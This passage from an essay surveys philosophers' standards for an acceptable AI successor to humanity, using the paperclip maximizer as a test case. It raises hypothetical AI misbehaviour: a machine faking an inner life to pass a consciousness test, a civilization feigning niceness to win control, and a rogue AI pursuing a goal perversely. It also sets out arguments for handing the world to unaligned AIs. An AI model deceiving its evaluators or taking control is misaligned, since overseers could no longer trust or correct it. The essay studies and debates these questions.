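The essayist with the two buttons listed six traits to estimate how likely a tolerable successor was. Other conditional successionists start with the traits they would require in a successor before being content with humanity's disappearance. They all intend to exclude a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing, but one of their proposals may not exclude it, and several allow futures that look nearly as bad.

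### Faggella's flame

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. In the essay that introduced the phrase, he defines it as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future path of life.

That definition doesn't say much on its own, because people would gladly prefer different things. Faggella fills it in with two traits, which he also discussed with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (2026):

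- *Consciousness.* The successor has experiences, ideally richer and more varied than ours.
- *Autopoiesis*, or self-creation. The successor keeps developing new abilities and discovering new kinds of value, and never settles into a final state.

Faggella connects the second trait to "potentia", a word he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that everything strives to go on existing. Faggella uses it for all the powers that help living things do this, including shells, eyesight, camouflage, language and the ability to build a rocket. These powers have grown enormously since the first cells, and he sees no reason why they should stop growing with us. His favourite image is of life as a flame and each species as a torch that carries it for a while. Someone who cares about the flame will mind much more about it going out than about which torch carries it.

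An AI could be an unworthy successor because it feels nothing, or because it pursues one fixed goal and stops growing. The paperclip maximizer, as usually described, has both flaws. Faggella doesn't expect companies racing each other to produce a worthy successor by accident, and he has called for international coordination on advanced AI.

Whether a conscious paperclip maximizer meets Faggella's standard depends on what he means by potentia. If potentia is simply the power to persist, the maximizer passes, because a machine that has conquered several galaxies has more of that power than anything that ever lived. But Faggella seems to mean that potentia must keep growing without end. The maximizer would fail that test, because it would stop learning once it had settled on the best way to make paperclips, and might even melt down its research equipment for the metal.

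Even the varied civilization could fail Faggella's standard. Suppose that after a million years its members agree they have found a good way to live and decide to stay as they are. They still argue and write songs, but they stop acquiring new powers. Most people would say things had gone very well, but if Faggella is serious about endless growth, he has to say that the flame is dying.

### Rees and consciousness alone

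Martin Rees, the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, appeared in Faggella's interview series in August 2025. The title of the episode, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025), continues "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which states conditional successionism with consciousness as the condition.

Rees had believed for years that machines would take over. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), he argued that they would probably dominate Earth, because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of "wet" brains but do not limit silicon. He found it hard to believe that humans are the culmination of evolution, since the Sun has six billion years of fuel left. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he called humans and all their thoughts a "transient and primitive precursor" of a machine culture.

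At that stage he left open whether the machines would have an inner life. In his 2018 book *On the Future*, he wrote that the posthuman future looks bleak if they are zombies, with no inner life, but asked why we shouldn't welcome their dominance if they are conscious.

If consciousness is the only requirement, a conscious paperclip maximizer qualifies as a successor, though whether it would have value is a separate question. Even a galaxy of machines in constant agony would qualify, since agony is an experience. Rees surely wouldn't step aside for those machines, so the standard needs at least a condition on what the successor's experiences are like.

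The title probably condenses his view. According to The Trajectory, he would find the loss of our species less tragic than wasting the chance to seed a "vastly more diverse and potent future". If the standard includes diversity, both paperclip universes and the copies fail it.

Anyone who wants to follow Rees's advice also has to find out whether the machines are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, in which people ask a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. A being with experiences is supposed to grasp these ideas easily. But Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could pass without difficulty, presumably because they have read so much human writing on these subjects. An AI that wanted the world for some other purpose would also have a strong reason to pass. If people stepped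 aside for a machine that convincingly described an inner life it didn't have, they could still end up with unconscious paperclips as their successors.

### Shiller and better lives

Shiller asks for more than consciousness. He wants successors whose lives are significantly better than human lives and who make more efficient use of resources. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to benefit ourselves a little at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice also changes which people are born. Burning fossil fuels for our own gain is an example.
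2. There is no clear line between refusing to make the future worse and choosing to make it better. So if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should.
3. Those generations don't have to be biological. It is morally irrelevant that artificial children would be silicon and wouldn't come from our bodies.
4. Human lives are far from the best possible. People age, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly. Designers could leave all this out.
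5. The Earth's resources are finite, and would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
6. So we should arrange for such creatures to replace us.

Many people will resist the second step, because they think failing to help is less bad than doing harm. Shiller answers that the distinction hardly applies to the far future. Different choices bring different people into existence, so neither choice makes any particular future person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

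The phrase "low cost to ourselves" seems a weaker part of the argument. Shiller thinks the last humans needn't despair, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. But someone like Panickssery, who wouldn't swap her relatives for better people, would consider the end of her species an enormous loss even if everyone was comfortable throughout.

Shiller also leaves open what makes one life better than another, and the verdicts on the test futures depend on it. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, describes several explanations of why human lives matter more than those of other animals. If the explanation is our capacity for pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. A successionist who cares only about happiness will accept the identical blissful minds, and will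 probably rank them first, because nothing else gets as much happiness out of the same matter. If the explanation is instead our capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship, the blissful minds look poor because they don't do anything.

Views like Immanuel Kant's start from rationality, including the ability to think abstractly about our duties to one another. A paperclip maximizer might be extremely good at such reasoning, if only because it would help it predict philosophers' behavior.

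Shiller considers more than a successor's happiness. In reply to the objection that imperfection gives human life its depth, he grants that people who always got what they wanted might have lives that were "happy but meaningless". But he says designers could add obstacles by making creatures with gambling problems, or creatures that look for romantic love and mostly fail because of their own insecurities. He doubts that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery.

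He argues similarly about variety. He concedes that a world of identical creatures would lack something, but thinks artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do, since humans share one physiology and largely the same interests. He also thinks that if the human species is worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as pandas are, a token number of people in small communities would be enough.

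The conscious paperclip maximizer fails Shiller's standard mainly because of how it would use resources, rather than because of its goal. Shiller wants resources to go to creating and sustaining good lives, and this AI would use nearly all of them to make paperclips. Even if the AI were very happy, the result would be only one good life for a vast amount of resources.

### An heir that need not feel anything

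Lavazza and Vilaça want a successor that passes on what is valuable about humanity. They say our heirs should at least be "sentient (conscious) or rational", which means a rational heir could qualify without being conscious. They would prefer conscious heirs but doubt that engineers can make them yet, so their more realistic plan uses humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people.

The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes a robot can replace her daughter if the girl dies. If enough robots copied the voices, memories and tastes of enough people, something like our society could continue after a climate disaster. Since humans would never agree on which people to copy or which traits to pass on, Lavazza and Vilaça would leave that choice to a machine-learning algorithm.

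They have three reasons for thinking that a society of robots without feelings would keep part of humanity's value. The robots could behave well towards each other, even without moral feelings. They could go on adding to knowledge, and they might one day restart life from chemicals and steer its evolution back towards creatures that feel. The last reason is the most persuasive, because it makes the robots something like a seed bank. But a seed bank is valuable because of what may grow from it, so this reason would no longer hold if the robots never managed to restart life.

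Erler compares existence without consciousness to sleepwalking, and thinks the proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* he suggests reading it as a case for learning how to engineer consciousness and test for it. He grants that unconscious robots might count as continuations of us on some theories of personal identity, which require only the right chain of memories, beliefs and desires, but he doubts that most people would want to continue in that condition.

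The paperclip maximizer is a problem for the minimum requirement because, on a loose reading, it qualifies without feeling anything, simply by being highly rational in choosing means to its end. Lavazza and Vilaça almost certainly don't intend this, since they expect the algorithm to select for traits such as an aversion to harming others. But they also consider the possibility that a superintelligence wipes out humanity before the robots are ready. They suggest such a superintelligence might be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it. They can't say whether it would be the ideal heir, but they think it "would certainly incorporate much of what humans have been and done." They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but still had both good and bad descendants.

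The smiley-face AI would fit that description, since humans educated it too. It incorporates what humans have been only in the sense that it reproduces their outward appearance.

Erler also thinks a rogue AI is unlikely to qualify. In the standard scenario, an AI, typically not conscious, takes a goal people gave it and pursues it in a perverse way, for example by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure quickly. Its makers wanted a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities of a good heir. He adds that if a friendly network of successors could stop a rogue AI from interfering with the plan, it could presumably save the humans as well.

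Lavazza and Vilaça could drop the passage about the super-successor and keep the rest. Their main proposal requires people to choose the successors' traits in advance, and nobody would choose to make them obsessed with smiley faces.

### Alexander's list and the alien fleet

Scott Alexander's standard, which he lists at Astral Codex Ten, has several parts, beginning with consciousness. He writes that erasing consciousness from the universe forever would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss".

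He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. The identical blissful minds fit this standard poorly, because if every copy has the same experience forever, it is hard to see what makes them different people.

The rest of the list is art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Alexander notes that an AI with almost any goal will develop some of these. Even a paperclip maximizer will study physics to build better machines. Art is less certain, because if humans make it mostly to impress one another, AIs with a different sort of individuality may not make any. Music seems to him a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI built strictly for one purpose might have none.

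Science is a poor test of a successor, since even a paperclip maximizer would pass it. Music is a better test, but requiring it would be odd, because a civilization of deaf philosophers would still have value. Alexander doesn't treat any item on his list as strictly necessary or say how many a successor must have. He also allows that the successors' art might still be art even if it meant as little to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would to a caveman.

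Alexander doesn't expect humans to secure these qualities by merging with the machines. He notes that people could have had swords and guns surgically built into their arms, but sensibly chose not to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a program together could beat a program alone, but after that the human added nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before anyone knows how to merge.

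Meeting the whole list isn't enough for Alexander, since he would fight the alien fleet even though its crew have hopes and dreams. He considers whether this makes him a speciesist, and compares himself to a Native American who doesn't want English colonists to wipe out his people. It would be very strange to call that man a racist. Alexander thinks that if the aliens want to kill humanity, they aren't as superior as they believe. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that "didn't want to replace us by force."

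Humans die out peacefully in all five test futures, so a ban on *using* force excludes none of them. But Alexander's wording is about what the AI wants. A paperclip maximizer that waits for the last human to die of old age has no objection to killing. It waits because waiting takes fewer resources, and it would act differently if killing took fewer. On this reading, the condition tests the successor's character, and the maximizer fails even if it never hurts anyone. However, a patient maximizer and a gentle AI would look exactly alike for as long as waiting took fewer resources.

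The table compares these standards, along with happiness alone, on the five futures.

| Standard | Unconscious paperclips | Unconscious smiley faces | Conscious paperclips | Identical blissful minds | A varied civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness alone | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Happiness alone | Fails | Fails | Passes if the AI enjoys its work | Passes | Passes if its members are happy |
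| Consciousness and endless self-creation (Faggella) | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Passes while it keeps growing |
| Better lives, efficiently sustained (Shiller) | Fails | Fails | Fails because of the waste | Passes, with something lost | Passes |
| Handing down human value (Lavazza and Vilaça) | Fails, unless clever planning counts as being rational | Unclear | Meets only the minimum | Meets only the minimum | Passes if it inherits enough from us |
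| Conscious individuals with art and curiosity (Alexander) | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Passes |

### Turning a standard up to the maximum

The table presents every standard as a test that a successor passes or fails. A standard can also be a quantity to increase, and standards of this kind tend to fail in a different way. L Rudolf L, the critic who distinguished control from experience, gives three examples of measures that people have proposed as what matters in the universe.

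One standard is complexity. A common measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million copies of the letter A. A novel requires a much longer one, although its grammar and repeated words allow some shortcuts. A million letters chosen at random allow almost no shortcuts, so the program has to contain nearly the whole text. By this measure, the most complex possible universe is random noise.

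Another is entropy, roughly the physicist's measure of disorder, which Verdon's civilizations would increase by using so much energy. At maximum entropy, the universe is a thin, evenly spread gas in which nothing happens. The third is negative entropy, or "negentropy", which people sometimes suggest because living things are so orderly. At maximum negentropy, the universe is frozen and motionless at absolute zero.

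Two opposite measures both lead to a dead universe. Whatever people like about life must lie somewhere between them, so a successionist might look for a quantity that peaks in the middle. One candidate comes from 2014, when Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated cream mixing into coffee and measured how much complicated structure was visible from a distance. The amount was low while the cream sat on top, high while the two swirled together, and low again once they had mixed. An AI that maximized this quantity might well fill the universe with half-mixed coffee and cream, even though the quantity matches most people's idea of what is interesting much better than entropy does.

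A successor that maximized happiness would be about as bad as a paperclip maximizer for the people whose atoms it used, even though happiness is valuable. In his 2024 essay "Being Nicer than Clippy", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the paperclip maximizer with total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. He points out that a utilitarian would also have a use for people's atoms, which could be made into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

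A plan to maximize pleasure and a plan to maximize paperclips both find the most efficient source of the one thing that counts and convert everything into it. A utilitarian can fairly reply that maximizing pleasure has a far better result, since somebody enjoys the pleasure and nobody enjoys the paperclips.

Suppose a successor has 100 tons of matter, and each ton scores 5 points if it becomes blissful minds and 3 points if it becomes art. Splitting the matter evenly gives 400 points, while using all of it for blissful minds gives 500. As long as every ton put to a given use scores the same, the highest total comes from putting all the matter into whichever use scores most per ton, even if its lead is tiny.

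In a story by L Rudolf L, a "forest successionist" asks a walker what he likes about the plants. The walker says that they grow, smell nice, have bugs living in them and rustle in the wind. The forest successionist then offers plastic plants with more of each property. L Rudolf L doubts that anyone can define love or meaning well enough for an AI to increase the properties in the definition, drop everything else and lose nothing. He rejects the argument that people would choose the improved version again once they had tried it, because this is also true of fentanyl.

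One reader thought this was a straw man, because a plastic forest is obviously worse, and described a forest that would be better. It would have redwood-sized trees with natural handholds, high walkways, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, bears that never attack people, and no ticks. The reader wouldn't want every forest to be like this, because variety matters too.

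The forest sounds appealing, and the example shows that people can recognise an improvement without a formula for it. But the reader judged a detailed picture by ordinary human taste, and a standard for successors has to keep working when nobody with that taste is left to judge.

A conditional successionist can also reply that she never asked a successor to maximize anything. She said only that she wouldn't accept one without consciousness, which doesn't require it to produce as much consciousness as it can. That is a good answer to the half-stirred coffee. But a successor can meet a minimum requirement with few resources. A paperclip maximizer that had to support a conscious, varied, music-loving civilization could put one on a small moon and turn everything else into paperclips. Shiller's token communities of humans would satisfy a demand to preserve our species in much the same way. Conditional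 successionists therefore have to specify how much of the future must be good, and if they answer "as much as possible", they are asking the successor to maximize after all.

### Many values, or none fixed in advance

The natural reply, valuing several things at once as Alexander does, helps less than one would expect. The successor with 100 tons of matter valued both bliss and art but made no art.

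A standard with several values can avoid a universe made of one thing if plenty of one value can't make up for having none of another. For example, if the successor multiplies its score for bliss by its score for art, a universe of pure bliss scores zero and an even split does best. Counting each additional unit of the same thing for slightly less would also produce a mixture.

The successor might then work out which small civilization has the ideal amounts of everything and build an identical copy around every star. This is the best plan if the scores of separate civilizations add up. Anyone who objects to it has to value variety between civilizations too, and specify how different two civilizations must be.

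Each of these repairs is reasonable, but the list keeps getting longer, and an AI smarter than the people who wrote the list will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Still, a plural standard that fails will probably fail less badly than a simple one, since a universe full of copies of one good civilization is far better than a universe of paperclips.

Other successionists try to avoid a list of standards altogether. One reader of L Rudolf L's essay thought it was unfair to treat potentia as another quantity to increase. On this reader's interpretation, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, for instance how decentralized and curious it should be, and the best process is one in which life grows more complex while respecting the individuals who take part.

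Carlsmith seems to have had something similar in mind in his interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, where the "successor" is a wiser civilization that uses AI, not any single machine. In Forethought's newsletter, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also favours an open-ended handoff. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* proposes handing off to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once people have made sure that these AIs are aligned, coherent and well-tested.

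An open-ended standard has the advantage that nobody has to know today what will be worth having in a billion years, because later thinkers can correct early mistakes. A paperclip maximizer fails this standard because it would never let its goal change.

Novelty alone is too weak a standard, since random noise is always new. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that a system is open-ended for some observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer keeps being surprised, but the more she has seen, the better she can make sense of what comes next. Television static isn't learnable, because watching it for an hour doesn't help her make sense of the rest, and an endless row of paperclips isn't novel, because it stops surprising her after the first few.

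This standard handles both noise and paperclips, which none of the simpler measures could do. But the result depends on who the observer is. A maximizer's constantly improving factories might fascinate a human engineer for a thousand years, while the art of Alexander's successors might look like static to us and be wonderful to them. Using a human observer would rule out successors that are too far beyond us and bring the standard close to a demand for alignment. If the successor is the observer, it is judging itself.

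An open-ended process might also lead somewhere terrible. Suppose the reflective AIs think for a million years and conclude that the best use of the universe is paperclips. A successionist who accepts this outcome accepts paperclips as long as the right process led to them. If she rejects it, she has a list of requirements after all, even if the list only contains conclusions that good reflection must never reach. She might reply that good reflection would never reach this one. That is another version of the convergence claim, but it is more plausible than Lumpenspace's because it covers only AIs that people have chosen for caring about ethics, rather than all intelligent systems.

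The most defensible standard is probably a mixed one that leaves the future open but rules out a few outcomes, such as the end of all experience, vast suffering and getting permanently stuck. Faggella's two traits already come close to this, and adding a ban on misery would bring them closer. The mixed standard would give sensible results for all five futures, as long as "stuck" doesn't cover a contented civilization that could still change its mind.

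This standard would be much harder to apply than to state, because nobody can inspect an AI today and confirm that what it starts will still be open in a billion years. One forum commenter advises staying very uncertain about what we value in humanity and moving towards a posthuman society slowly and cautiously. Going slowly gives people time to notice that they have chosen the wrong standard, but it helps only while they still have enough control to stop.

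## Is a universe of paperclips worthless if the AI that makes them is conscious?

A conscious paperclip maximizer would meet a standard that requires only consciousness, but its universe might still be worthless. Most people imagine the maximizer as a machine that feels nothing, which makes it easy to conclude that everything of value is gone. One forum writer thinks a universe of paperclips could well be good if the AI enjoys making them.

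If such a universe contains anything good, it could be the paperclips themselves, the maximizer's experiences, the maximizer getting what it wants, or the lives of any minds it creates as workers. Theories of welfare, which are accounts of what makes a life go well, differ on which of these count.

### Pleasure and pain

The paperclips themselves are the least promising source of value in such a universe. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either, so someone who agrees with him might find a little value in a well-made paperclip. But few people think unseen beauty matters that much, and a mass of identical paperclips isn't very beautiful anyway.

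Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain, so a hedonist would need to know how the maximizer feels, not just that it is conscious. Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* defends a "phenomenal theory" on which consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning a being whose life can go better or worse for it. A conscious maximizer would be a welfare subject on this theory, but its life could still be going terribly. It might feel satisfaction at every new clip, or it might feel constant anxiety about the clips it hasn't made yet, which would motivate it at least as well.

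If the AI enjoys making paperclips, a hedonist has to count that pleasure, but there may not be much of it. The maximizer has no reason to keep more of its mind running than the project needs, because it could turn the extra hardware into paperclips. Near the end of the project, it would have a reason to turn most of itself into paperclips too.

The workers could matter more, because there would probably be a huge number of them. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so one central mind couldn't run distant factories directly and would probably need local minds to do it. These might suffer, as one of Christiano's readers feared, and the maximizer would have little reason to care. Humans evolved some sympathy for one another because they had to live together, which an AI with no equals wouldn't have to do. But if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness that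 most factory controllers would lack, there might be much less of it. So a hedonist would need to know more before calling the conscious paperclip universe worthless, and it could turn out to be much worse than that.

### Getting what you want

On preference-satisfaction views, a life goes well when the subject gets what it wants, whatever that is. These views seem to offer the strongest case that a conscious maximizer's universe of paperclips has value, because the maximizer would have got more of what it wanted than any creature before it.

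Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe that contains one organism, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers. Nobody else is there to object, so Tomasik thinks it is in some sense right for Chris to stack dominoes. Then Dorothy arrives. She wants only to prevent domino towers, and wants this twice as strongly as Chris wants to build them, so it is now best if there are no towers. Extending this to any number of beings gives preference utilitarianism, which tries to satisfy everyone's preferences in proportion to their strength.

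Chris is more or less a paperclip maximizer, so a maximizer alone in the universe should make its paperclips. While humans are alive, several billion people are in Dorothy's position, and their preferences count against the paperclips. Those preferences might still count after a peaceful extinction, because people can have preferences about things they will never see. Tomasik gives the example of deep ecologists who want nature left untouched even if nobody is around to observe it. Someone who thinks the wishes of the dead matter could say that nearly everyone who ever lived would have opposed the paperclips.

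It is hard to know how much weight to give the maximizer's preferences, though. Economists represent an agent's preferences between gambles with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand changes none of the agent's choices, so we can't tell from those choices how strongly it wants a paperclip compared with how strongly a person wants to live. If each clip counted even slightly, and the total kept rising with every clip, the maximizer's preferences would eventually outweigh everyone else's.

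Preference utilitarians usually limit which preferences count. Many count only what an agent would want if it were wiser and better informed, which rules out many foolish human wishes. This test wouldn't rule out the maximizer's desire for paperclips, because a better-informed maximizer would still want them.

Another possible limit is to count only desires about the subject's own life. If a stranger on a train tells you about her illness and you hope she recovers, it is odd to say that your life goes better if she recovers years later without your knowing. The maximizer wants paperclips to exist, and that desire would be equally fulfilled if something else made them after the maximizer was destroyed. Under this limit, the maximizer could get everything it wants and be no better off.

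A mind can also want something without liking it, as some drug addicts seem to. Tomasik thinks liking should normally take priority over wanting, and expects that most addicts would rather not have their cravings. The maximizer, however, doesn't wish to lose its desire. If it hated every moment of its work and still wanted only to continue, it would resemble a pig in Tomasik's essay whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. He imagines that a mind could end up like that if a signal from its emotional centre were reversed on the way to the part that controls action. Considering what happens inside such a mind, he is inclined to think the suffering should stop, even though the creature behaves as if it wants more.

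### Wanting without feeling

If preferences matter whether or not anyone feels them, even the unconscious maximizer's universe might contain some good. But a thermostat then seems to have preferences about the temperature. Tomasik accepts this, though he gives thermostats so little weight that he would probably rather thwart ten million of them than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

Mogensen, in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, defends a more restrictive account on which a desire has to involve affect, roughly an emotional response to the thing desired. One reader objected that this excludes too much, because an unemotional being like a Vulcan from *Star Trek* could still judge that some things are better than others and worth pursuing, and many people would call that a desire. It isn't clear that the maximizer has desires even on the reader's account. It may simply choose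 whatever leads to more paperclips, with no view about whether they are *good*, and a bare tendency to choose something seems a poor reason to care whether it happens.

In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether a being has to be a welfare subject to matter morally. He points out that some of our obligations to people aren't about promoting their welfare. Warren Quinn distinguished a morality of "humanity", which is about kindness, from a morality of "respect". If you read a friend's diary and she never finds out, you may not have harmed her, but you have still failed to respect her.

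An unfeeling AI that ran its own life might conceivably deserve respect of this kind. But respect for an agent doesn't make its achievements valuable. It might give people a reason not to enslave a harmless paperclip maximizer that already exists, but no reason to build one, much less to let one take over the galaxy.

Some people go further and treat agency as what matters most. Pumo's *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism* argues that the good for any agent, conscious or not, is to have more choice. Pumo rejects a simple version of this view, on which the best universe might be full of tiny programs whose goals are always met, because agency depends on how things are connected. If someone took a person apart and kept every cell alive in its own comfortable box, the separate cells could not do what the person could, however many there were.

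Pumo calls the paperclip maximizer "net worse than a rock" despite its enormous agency, because a rock is inert while the maximizer uses its abilities to close off every option except one. Under this theory, it makes no difference how badly the maximizer wants paperclips or whether it has powerful feelings about them. Ideally, someone would remove the obsession and save the rest of the mind. The theory is speculative, as its introduction states, and it is unclear how anyone would measure the depth of a choice. But it shows that a person can value unfeeling agents and still have a strong reason to oppose this one.

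Objective-list theories say that certain things are good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship and pleasure. The maximizer would gain a lot of knowledge, at least until it needed no more. It might also achieve a lot, because some philosophers think a very difficult feat can be valuable even if its goal is trivial, as with building a ship in a bottle. It would have no friends, and its workers would at most have colleagues. So on most lists its life would be lopsided but not worthless. If these things are good only for conscious beings, as Lee's theory implies, none of them would be good for an unconscious maximizer.

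### Christiano's good successors

Anyone deciding whether to hand the world to an AI also needs a standard for how good a successor must be. Paul Christiano's 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", defines an AI as a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. He is mostly asking what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth.

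Christiano separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI might be a moral patient, so that people can wrong it by making it suffer, and it might also have preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A cruel man is a moral patient, and nobody should torture him, but that is no reason to help him with his plans. Christiano worries that compassionate people who argue for treating AIs well will end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. He thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than whether it can suffer.

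One reader wanted to study consciousness first, to estimate how much good experience each possible future would contain. Christiano replied that if you aren't happy with an AI getting what it wants, what it wants probably won't happen to overlap with what you value. Even if the things it wants turn out to be conscious and have valuable experiences, he doubts there would be much of that value, "because no one is optimizing for it."

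He rejects sympathy for every AI because he thinks it rests on comparing AIs to children, when comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. Optimists picture our automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art, but he finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo doing so and maximizing some strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either comparison is very good. The PepsiCo example is still more useful than the paperclips, because people deliberately build organisations that pursue a single number.

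He also expects that companies will be able to make AIs that are extremely good at winning sympathy. If people respond to whatever seems most human, they could hand the universe to the automated PepsiCo, and anyone who objected would look like a monster. He accepts that people could also make the opposite mistake and mistreat AIs that deserve better. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, likewise think a morally acceptable course of AI development must avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration.

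### Swapping planets with strangers

Many alignment researchers told Christiano that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He disagrees, and his argument starts from the golden rule. He would feel uncomfortable about the people of Earth ruining things for the people of Alpha Centauri, even if the aliens could never return the favour, because he would want them to treat us well if the positions were reversed. An unaligned AI might be like those aliens, except that we have all the power because we got here first. A good cosmic citizen might therefore prefer to hand over control to a strange AI rather than risk extinction.

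He finds this very convincing if the AI comes from the same range of possible civilizations that we do. To get such an AI, he imagines a method that he admits is implausible:

1. People simulate a planet like Earth, and restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours.
2. They test whether this civilization is "nice", meaning that it would make the same offer to a civilization it had simulated instead of risking extinction.
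3. If it passes, they show it the real world and give it control.

The simulated people would be less advanced than us at first, but they might run a thousand times faster and soon overtake us. Because they would live in computers, they would also be less vulnerable to ecological disaster, and they would be better able to keep up with any AI they built.

Suppose a thousand civilizations face this choice. If they all gamble, about a hundred go extinct. If they all hand over their planets, each can expect to gain a new one when another civilization simulates it, so nobody has to go extinct. The test in the second step is meant to exclude selfish civilizations, which would accept a planet but never give one away. If only one civilization in ten passes, the search takes ten times as many resources, but Christiano thinks the deal could still be worth it.

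He doesn't think this requires unselfishness. We can't be sure we aren't in somebody else's simulation, with the simulators watching to see whether we are nice. If we are in one, making the offer could get us out.

One commenter pointed out that the test is harder than it looks. A civilization that would hand control to anyone is a bad successor, because the world might then go to someone awful. So the successor must also check whether *its* successor checks, and so on. A full simulation also uses less computing power than the civilization running it, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilizations unless people could predict behaviour without simulating everything. The commenter suspected that this might be about as difficult as alignment.

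Christiano thought it looked easier. Anyone who can rerun evolution can test the same people under many conditions and show them fake results for the experiments they run. Simulating a person who *believes* she has seen the result of a huge computation takes about as much computing power as simulating any other person.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a response written partly with language models, notes that the argument depends heavily on the word "nice" and that a simulated civilization might only pretend to be nice. A paperclip maximizer would pretend if doing so gained it a planet. The response also raises the suffering of the simulated people, who would be as intelligent as we are and could presumably feel pain. This seems a serious problem for a method that restarts evolution until it goes well.

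Christiano calls the scheme insane and doesn't recommend it. He uses it to show that an unaligned AI could still deserve the universe, and he suspects that if one such AI exists, many do. The argument doesn't apply to AIs in general, because it depends on the AI having origins like ours and being willing to cooperate. An AI trained to maximize something for a company meets neither condition by default.

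Christiano treats building a good successor as Plan B. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would still strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let them keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. He doesn't demand that every later mind be aligned, though. According to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, his criterion for success is to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. In 2018 he guessed that an unaligned AI's value as a successor would make up for about 25 per cent of what we lose by building it, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

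### Barnett and the misleading paperclip

Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers them as a total utilitarian would, who wants as many happy or satisfied beings as possible and has no special interest in human preferences. If unaligned AIs will satisfy their own preferences anyway, it isn't obvious why changing those preferences to match ours would make the universe better.

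The usual answer is that an unaligned AI would be something like a paperclip maximizer. Barnett thinks this image is misleading for two reasons. First, he argues that a silly goal doesn't make a life worthless, and compares wanting a paperclip to wanting a luxury watch. Second, he thinks the goal probably won't be that silly. Companies train their models largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable, so he expects even unaligned AIs to have preferences similar but not identical to ours.

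The comparison with the watch is slightly too favorable to the maximizer. People who want luxury watches don't dismantle planets to make them, and they also have friends and go out to dinner. Their desire seems harmless because it takes up so little of their lives.

Barnett also thinks AIs will probably be conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, though the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it can't be very rare. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and machines could process information in the same way.

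His most original argument is about how people would use aligned AI. Most people aren't utilitarians, and he expects them to use it mainly to get more comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs doing the work are conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AI is cheaper, as it would in an unaligned economy. People also have preferences that conflict with a utilitarian's plans, such as leaving land wild when it could hold data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and plausibly close to zero.

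Barnett thinks alignment work is clearly valuable for people alive today, whose welfare he cares about, and for anyone who wants the human species to survive for its own sake, though he considers the second concern speciesist. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls it "largely arbitrary" to privilege human values over AI values, and says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, as he would with human children. A paperclip maximizer would take full control, which is much more than he says he would give.

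### The reply from deliberate altruism

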